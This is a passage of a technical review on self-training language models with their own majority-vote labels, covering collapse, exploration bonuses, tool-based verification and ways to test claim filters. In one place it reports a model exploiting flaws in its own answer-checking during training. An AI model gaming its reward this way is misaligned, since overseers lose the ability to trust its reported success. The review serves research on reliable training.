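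Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for sampling noise, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. They also changed some of the true labels, in one version at random and in another by marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The table shows each update's cosine with the update from unaltered labels. Sampling noise can push this cosine slightly above 1.

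| Labels changed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The distinction between scattered and shared errors also applies across problems. Giving the same wrong answer to one problem every time does little harm to a model's other answers if its mistakes elsewhere push the network in other directions. When the rule changed 30% of the labels, training moved slightly away from the truth, even though the other 70% were still correct.

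Self-training also corrected some wrong majority answers. Of 134 difficult problems that the model had not trained on, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change by chance if the answers were resampled. This is compatible with the result on 25 single problems, because in that case no other problems could influence the answer.

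Training on true answers still worked better. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers. This may be because the errors build up. Over nine consecutive steps, they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would, but much more slowly than the useful signal.

Not all of these gains show that the model became better at recognizing truth. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models, the family they trained, improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Some early progress may also come from the model learning to format its final answer as expected.

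The two studies also differ on fixed labels, which come from the original model's votes rather than the current model's. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as current ones, but produced an update much further from the one that true answers would give. Shafayat and colleagues reached similar accuracy with both kinds of label. They used a different model and trained it for longer, so fixed labels may be less efficient per step but still avoid collapse.

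Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions. Their experiments used only mathematics problems, but the mechanism supports this expectation. If a corpus contains hundreds of rewordings of the brain myth and the model votes "true" on each, the wrong labels all push the model in much the same direction, so they would not cancel out in a larger batch.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

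In the experiments on DAPO, training on more problems made collapse more likely, the opposite of what should happen if errors cancel across problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared training sets of different sizes, with 600 steps for each. Sets of 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, while sets of 512 or more consistently did. The small sets also changed the model less. Training on 32 problems moved it about half as far from the original model as training on 512 did.

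Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to a direction that all the problems share. In a simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and problem i has the score

zᵢ = uᵢ + λ·v.

The score favors the first answer if it is positive and the second if it is negative. The number uᵢ is specific to each problem, v is shared across all problems, and λ measures how strongly v affects each score. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number or for short answers.

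With N problems, each uᵢ receives only a 1/N share of the training signal, but v receives the signal from every problem. At first the problems' effects on v roughly cancel, because different problems favor different answers. Random sampling then shifts v slightly in one direction, and problems on which the model is still undecided amplify the shift. With three samples per vote, the model counts as undecided when the first answer has a probability between 21% and 79%. With a larger N, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each problem individually, so the shift has longer to grow.

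Collapse therefore becomes likely above a critical number of problems. Ding's simulations put it at about

N = 2.6 / (λ²·G), with G = ln[F_max / F(p)] and F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Here p is the initial probability of a problem's preferred answer, and F(p) is the average speed at which the votes push the problem toward that answer. Its maximum, F_max, is 0.096. If p is 62% and λ is 0.1, F(p) is 0.058, G is 0.51, and the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulations gave 536. Above this number, all the problems converged on the same answer. Accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance, while the reward rose to its maximum.

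Ding then trained small networks to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary network collapsed more often as the training set grew. Ding modified a second version by subtracting its output for the same digits with the halves swapped, which cancels any push that is the same for every input. This version never collapsed, but the collapse returned when Ding put a shared direction back in. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse, at least in small networks.

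Predicting collapse in advance is harder. Ding first trained the networks briefly on correct labels, then measured them before any self-training and used the measurements to predict in which settings most runs would collapse. The predictions were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. For one network that was safe according to the theory, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

The labels from a filter that marks claims "true" or "false" can share a bias, most obviously toward calling everything true. A common safeguard is to reward the model for keeping the two labels balanced overall. Ding tried this, and the network kept its answers balanced, but they came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task and accuracy still fell to chance. Balanced labels are therefore weak evidence that a filter still works.

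### Keeping minority answers available

Researchers also try to prevent collapse by encouraging exploration, which here means anything that keeps a model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how much is needed for a single problem with n possible answers. They first consider a reward equal to the probability that another sample agrees, combined with a pull of strength c toward an even spread over all the answers. There are three cases:

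- If c is below 1/n, the model almost always settles on the answer that was most probable at the start.
- If c is above n/[4(n − 1)], it always ends with an even spread.
- In between, the outcome depends on where it starts.

For ten answers, the limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. An even spread makes every answer equally likely, so the pull prevents collapse only by removing the model's preference entirely.

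A bonus for rare answers is less drastic. Hwang and Hwang add c·ln(1/s) to the reward, where s is the share of samples with the same answer. In a group of eight samples, an answer that occurs once gets a bonus of 2.08·c, and one that occurs seven times gets 0.13·c. The theory predicts that the bonus prevents collapse when c is above 1/ln(7), or about 0.51.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Adding the bonus after this division instead of before it makes the required c about two to three times as large.

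The test used 128 mathematics problems, half of them chosen because the model's most frequent answer was wrong. Without a bonus, the model had settled on a single answer for 66% to 79% of the problems by step 200 (excluding problems where it was nearly certain from the start). A bonus with c = 0.6 reduced this to less than 2% when added before the division, but left it at 62% to 77% when added afterward.

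With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% for plain voting, but a single sample was correct only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1%. When a separately trained model picked the best of 32 samples, its choice was correct 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% with plain voting. Its choice was correct more often, 60.3% of the time, when the samples came from the original model before self-training.

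Hwang and Hwang also prove that an exploration bonus that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority. For a single problem, the order of the answers' probabilities never changes, so a myth that starts out more probable than its correction stays more probable. Updates from other problems can change the order, as in the experiments with wrong votes, but the bonus itself does not favor true answers.

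Another remedy is to take the votes from a different source. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two in *Co-rewarding*. In one version, the majority answer to a reworded question serves as the label for the original question, and vice versa. In the other, the votes come from a second copy of the model. This copy is updated slowly to match the one being trained, so a sudden shift in the trained model's answers does not immediately change the labels.

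Both versions made training more stable. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 93.7% with reworded questions, 92.4% with the slow copy, and 89.8% with ordinary votes. On harder competition problems, both versions did better than ordinary votes on one test (51.2% and 53.5%, compared with 49.1%) and slightly worse on another (15.1% and 14.5%, compared with 15.8%). Rewording questions should expose answers that depend on the wording, but it is unlikely to catch the brain myth, which a model may repeat however the question is worded.

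### Training on generated text over several generations

A model can also affect later training without votes or rewards if its text becomes part of the next model's corpus. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described how models deteriorate when each generation trains on text from the previous one. They called this model collapse. Ding points out that it is a different failure from collapse under majority-vote rewards.

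Random sampling alone can lose information. Suppose a fact appears on one in 1,000 pages about a subject, and a model that reproduces these frequencies exactly writes 1,000 new pages. The probability that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on the new pages, it cannot recover a fact missing from them.

Common claims are affected more slowly. If 10% of the pages correct the brain myth and 90% repeat it, the shares drift at random from one generation to the next until one version disappears. In this simple model, each version's chance of surviving equals its initial share, so the correction has a 90% chance of eventually disappearing.

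Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models need not collapse if the real data stays in the corpus and the generated text accumulates alongside it. Suppose, in the same example, that each generation adds 1,000 pages and deletes nothing. The second batch makes up half of the corpus, the third a third, and the fourth a quarter, so each new batch shifts the frequencies less than the one before. The standard deviation of the correction's final share is less than 0.8 percentage points, no matter how many generations follow, so the share will almost certainly stay between 7% and 13%.

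This protects rare facts but does not remove errors, and the myth also stays near 90%. If a filter deletes original pages that disagree with the majority, rare facts lose this protection. It would therefore be safer to keep an untouched copy of the original corpus and apply each new filter to that copy, so that a page deleted by mistake in one round can return in the next.

One can also filter the generated text before training on it. Shafayat and colleagues note that most earlier self-improvement methods include this step, in which either the model itself or a separately trained verifier selects what to keep. Feng and colleagues argued in 2025 that using generated data at scale requires verification. Filtering helps to the extent that the verifier can detect errors the model would otherwise repeat.

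### Checking answers before training on them

A model can sometimes check an answer more reliably than it can find one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tests this on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic.

The researchers rewarded a model for solutions that it judged to be correct. At around step 200 the rewards became less accurate, as the model began to exploit flaws in its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model improved with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. The researchers class this method as an external reward, but the model does all the checking, so the method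 involves no external feedback in the sense used here.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses external feedback, because it checks solutions by running programs. A second language model translates each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes instead of one.

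For example, suppose six of ten solutions have the same wrong answer and four have the correct one. The verifier confirms three of the correct solutions and, by mistake, one of the wrong ones. If a confirmed solution counts as five votes and an unconfirmed one as one vote, the wrong answer gets 5 + 5 = 10 votes and the correct answer gets 1 + 15 = 16. The correct answer wins, although it was in the minority and the verifier made mistakes.

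The table shows results for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, AIME.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Majority vote | 15.8% |
| Vote with a second model's judgment, no program | 18.3% |
| Vote with a second model that runs programs | 20.8% |

The full method beat the plain vote by five points, which amounts to one or two problems, although each figure averages many attempts. It also beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, mostly by a few points. The second model could solve only 1.7% of the competition problems on its own, so the gain probably comes from the checking rather than from that model's knowledge of mathematics. When the trained model wrote its own checks, its accuracy was 16.7%.

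The advantage was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The original model solved 52.1% of them. Training on majority votes reduced this to 48.6%, while adding a program that checks logical consistency raised it to 78.5%. A program can enforce all the rules of such a puzzle, so its check is nearly complete if the second model has translated the solution correctly.

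That translation is the weak point. The second model's verdicts on solutions to the math problems were right only 73.2% of the time. Because it also rejected correct solutions, discarding every unconfirmed solution was less reliable than giving the confirmed ones extra votes. With a very weak model as the verifier, the labels were less stable than under plain voting.

Programs can check calculations, code and logical rules, but most claims in a general corpus involve none of these. To check a date in a history article or the brain myth, a verifier would need a reliable source. Another language model trained on similar text has probably learned the same myth.

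## Testing a filter before relying on it

Someone filtering a real corpus has no labels showing which claims are false, so a filter can easily look better than it is. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims are false, and a filter catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 10% of the true ones. It removes 240 false claims and 970 true ones, so only about one in five of its flags is correct. The error rate falls from 3% to 0.7%, but a tenth of the true claims are lost.

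By the standards of earlier sections, this is a good filter. Its AUROC of 0.85 is higher than that of the contradiction finder CLAIRE and about the same as GPT-4.1's average. Most of its flags are wrong because there are 32 true claims for every false one. The same filter would look far better in a test with equal numbers of each:

| Share of claims that are false | Share of flags that are right |
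|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 1% | 7% |

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a filter when few claims are false. The filter classifies 89.7% of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a filter that flags nothing would get 97% right.

Suppose half of the 300 falsehoods are shared errors that the filter never catches, while it still catches 80% of the rest. It removes 120 falsehoods and leaves 180, of which 150 are shared errors. The error rate falls only to 2%, and about one flag in nine marks an actual falsehood. Running the same filter again would not remove the 150 shared errors.

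### Stress tests of existing methods

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient. They built datasets in which truth competes with a more salient feature, nearly all the training examples have the same label, or some claims have no right answer. They tested prompts and probes, including CCS and bootstrapped few-shot labeling, on Llama 3.1 models. They also tested a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder tasks.

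In one test, methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the two answers, picked at random. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense changed it by less than 2. This is probably because the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

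Salient features also mislead these methods when nobody has inserted them. In a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, factual correctness was unrelated to political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its correctness. With a prompt about whether news comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness. A filter with this fault could remove one political side's claims while appearing to remove falsehoods.

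CCS probes did much worse when trained only on correct mathematics solutions, but no worse when trained only on incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, because subtracting the average activations should remove the difference between true and false in both cases. An ordinary corpus is closer to the set of correct solutions, since most of its claims are true.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. In a shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that results were poor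 even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and scores in between to the opinions. The researchers measured this with

relative confidence = ½·Var(M) / Var(all),

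where Var(M) is the variance of the mathematics scores and Var(all) is the variance of an equal mixture of both kinds. If half the mathematics scores are 0, the other half are 1, and every opinion gets 0.5, the result is 100%. If the two kinds of score are spread in the same way, it is 50%.

Some methods without labels for this task had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but all such methods stayed below 60%, so they were about as confident on opinions as on mathematics. Bootstrapped few-shot labeling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, and some unsupervised probes had mainly learned to distinguish mathematics from politics.

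Combining methods helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the number comparisons. They also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the labeled comparisons together. Only one method, a type of multi-probe combination, tracked factual correctness on the political statements, but it failed on the news comments. No method did reliably well on all the tests.

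The researchers warn that such failures can go undetected, because unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has the correct answers needed to measure how well they work. A method could do well on standard tests but fail on the real task, without anyone noticing until it caused serious harm.

### How much outside help each check needs

Many of these failures can be found before a filter touches the real corpus, often without external feedback. The amounts in this table are rough estimates:

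| Check | What it measures | External feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plant scattered errors | Share of slips caught | None |
| Plant shared errors | Share of myths caught | None |
| Include rare truths | False alarms on unusual claims | About 100 lookups |
| Vary the proportion of falsehoods | Dependence on balanced data | None |
| Insert irrelevant features | Verdicts that follow something other than truth | None |
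| Compare with random removal | Whether the filter's choices help the retrained model | Several hundred verified test items |
| Track accuracy during retraining | Collapse | About 200 verified items |
| Look up a random sample of real claims | Errors that the filter misses | 300 to 1,000 lookups |

### Planting known errors

A tester can plant scattered errors by changing dates, names or numbers in randomly chosen claims and recording which claims were changed. The altered claims are almost certainly false, even if a few of the originals were already false, so nobody has to fact-check them.

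*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses this approach for category labels. After planting errors, the researchers measured what share of the flags were right and what share of the errors the detectors caught. They then removed the flagged examples and measured the effect on the model's accuracy. They kept the error rates realistic, since common benchmarks contain at most about 10% wrong labels and other studies had planted far more. If the corpus already contains errors, this test makes a filter look slightly worse than it is, because flagging one of those errors counts as a false alarm.

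Random changes are often too easy to detect. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) describes a harder version, in which the planted label is the wrong label to which a trained model assigns the highest probability. For text, one could replace a date with the model's own most probable wrong date. However, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) mentions that a test using model-generated errors may favor models similar to the one that generated them.

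Chong and colleagues used human errors instead. They took tweets in which experts and crowd workers had separately labeled each word's part of speech. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label for about 20% of the words. The researchers replaced increasing numbers of expert labels with various kinds of human error, then trained a language model on the result.

The model's accuracy on correct labels stayed high when the label errors were random, but fell when they were human errors, which are more systematic. If the test set contained the same kind of human errors, the model's accuracy seemed to rise. Human errors were also harder to detect because the model's loss on them overlapped with its loss on correct labels. *AQuA* (2023), a tool for testing error detectors, offers seven ways to plant errors, including using the crowd's majority labels.

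To plant a shared error in text, a tester has to write the same falsehood into many documents in different words, then train the model on them before using it as a filter. Otherwise, the model could reject the falsehood using what it learned from the original corpus, and the test would not measure how it handles a myth it has learned. Leaving some correct pages in place and varying the share of pages that repeat the falsehood from 10% to 90% would show at what share the filter starts to fail.

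Catch rates for slips and myths should be reported separately. If a filter catches 80 of 100 planted slips and 5 of 100 planted myths, its average of 42.5% means little, because nobody knows the proportions of slips and myths in the real corpus. With 100 planted errors of one kind, a measured catch rate of 80% is accurate to within about 8 percentage points.

### Rare truths and irrelevant features

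A test set also needs true claims that look false, such as that a day on Venus is longer than its year. One could look up about 100 claims that each appear on only one page, keep the true ones, and count how many the filter flags. If it flags 10% of all true claims but 60% of these single-page ones, deleting everything it flags would remove most of the corpus's information about obscure subjects.

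Repeating the test with planted falsehoods making up 1%, 10% and 50% of the data would show whether the filter depends on balanced data. This check matters most for methods that adjust to the dataset, such as CCS. A fixed model that scores each claim separately gives the same scores whatever the proportion, but the share of flagged claims that are actually false still changes.

One can test whether a filter responds to salient features by adding a sentence such as "a professor agrees with this" to randomly chosen claims and counting how many verdicts change. Because the claims are chosen at random, the added sentence is unrelated to their truth, so any shift toward the professor's view is a fault that can be found without labels. Features already in the text, such as length or political leaning, are harder to judge because they may be related to accuracy. If the filter flags left-leaning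 pages twice as often as right-leaning ones, someone has to check a sample of both against outside sources to find out whether they differ in accuracy.

### Comparing with random removal

Filtering often lowered test scores but did less harm than removing the same number of examples at random, as the first section reported. Without the random comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a change in scores comes from which examples were removed and how much from having less data.

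Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, made this comparison for self-training. They trained a mathematics model on 1,000 problems with known answers and up to 3,000 more with majority-vote answers. Its average accuracy was 39.2% with all 3,000, 39.7% with a random 30% of them, and 41.8% with the 30% their method selected. So about half a point of the 2.6-point gain came from using fewer problems, although a difference that small could be chance.

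The test set for this comparison needs verified answers. If it contains the same errors as the corpus, a filter that keeps those errors will score higher than one that removes them, as the experiment with tweets suggests.

### Watching accuracy during retraining

Because the model's own score can keep rising during a collapse, one has to track accuracy on verified answers instead.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found that all their unsupervised methods eventually collapsed, so they stopped each run when accuracy peaked on a validation set. With the best of their five rewards, the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% from training on true answers. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from the start under every reward. Measuring accuracy on a verified set can show when to stop training,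 as with Qwen3-8B, or that training should not have begun, as with Llama 3.1 8B.

The best reward in this study only penalized long solutions. It used no information about whether an answer was correct or how confident the model was. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it worked by getting the model to finish within the length limit. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a self-training method can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

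With 200 verified items, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the test can detect a collapse but not a slow decline. The peak accuracy on those items will also be slightly too high, because chance partly determines which step looks best. Estimating the final accuracy on a separate verified set avoids this problem.

### Looking up a sample of real claims

Planted errors can show which kinds of falsehood a filter catches, but not how common each kind is in the corpus. Measuring that requires looking up a random sample of real claims, including some the filter kept. In the opening example, checking 300 kept claims would turn up about two falsehoods if the filter catches 80% of all errors, and about six if it misses the shared half. With 1,000 claims, the expected counts are 7 and 20, which are much easier to tell apart.

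Smaller samples can still set an upper limit on the error rate. If 59 randomly chosen claims are all true, then at most 5% of the whole set is false, with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies this kind of test to 29 groups of labeled examples for training deception detectors, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of groups. One group failed with 5 wrong labels among 299, one more than the test allowed. The estimated error rate across all the groups was 0.74%. A language model, Claude Fable 5, did most of the checking, so this method could miss errors that the model also makes.

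A verified sample can also show where automatic labels go wrong. For *Peerify* (2026), a test of how well models verify claims in peer reviews, people labeled 300 claims. The automatic labels matched theirs on 90.3%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. In 15 of the 29 disagreements, the automatic label was "partially supported" while people chose "supported" or "not supported", so someone using these labels would know to recheck the "partially supported" ones.

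Human checks can be unreliable too. Chong and colleagues noticed that some crowd workers in the audit of ten datasets had spent unreasonably little time on each flagged review, so they repeated the checks with stricter rules. The share of flags that workers confirmed fell from 55% to 41% for film reviews and from 73% to 51% for Amazon reviews. Checking a small sample carefully may be more useful than rushing through a large one.

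### Using verified labels for training

A few verified labels can also improve the model itself. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), training on 200 labeled reasoning problems gave 26.6% accuracy, and training on 3,000 gave 30.6%. The researchers used the 200 labels to train a small verifier, which selected 2,911 of the model's solutions to 100,000 unlabeled problems. Adding these solutions to the 200 labeled problems raised accuracy to 30.1%, nearly as high as with 3,000 labels.

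Yang and colleagues varied the number of known answers while keeping the total at 4,000 problems:

| Known answers | Other problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best of four methods) | 45,000 | 38.3% |
| 500 | 3,500 | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 43.8% |
| 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% |

The first 500 answers made the biggest difference, and each doubling after that added about one point. Every model's stopping point was chosen using a validation set, so even the result in the first row depended on some external feedback.

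The gains depended on how the researchers used the known answers. During training, they tracked the share of solutions to each problem that matched the known answer or, if there was none, the majority answer. Of the problems without known answers, they trained only on those where this share changed in a similar way to the average for problems with known answers. Mixing 1,000 known answers with 3,000 self-generated ones without this filter gave at most 40.0%, compared with 39.4% for the 1,000 known answers alone.

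It also matters which problems people label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared ways to spend a budget that covered 20% of the training problems, with majority votes as the usual source of the other answers:

| Labels from people | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected 20% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
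| All | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems barely helped because many of the other problems still had wrong majority answers, which led to collapse. The selective method uses two small classifiers trained on the labels collected so far. One estimates whether a majority answer is right, and the other estimates how much a correction would change training. The method keeps the answers most likely to be right, has people label the doubtful problems where a correction matters most, and drops the rest. For a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, selected labels on 40% of the problems worked as well as labels on all of them.

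These results come from reasoning problems, mostly mathematical ones, so the amounts may differ for claims in a corpus. Labels selected this way are also unsuitable for estimating the corpus's error rate, because they come disproportionately from doubtful cases. Someone who can look up 1,000 claims could check 300 chosen at random to estimate the error rate, and then check the 700 where a correction would help most.
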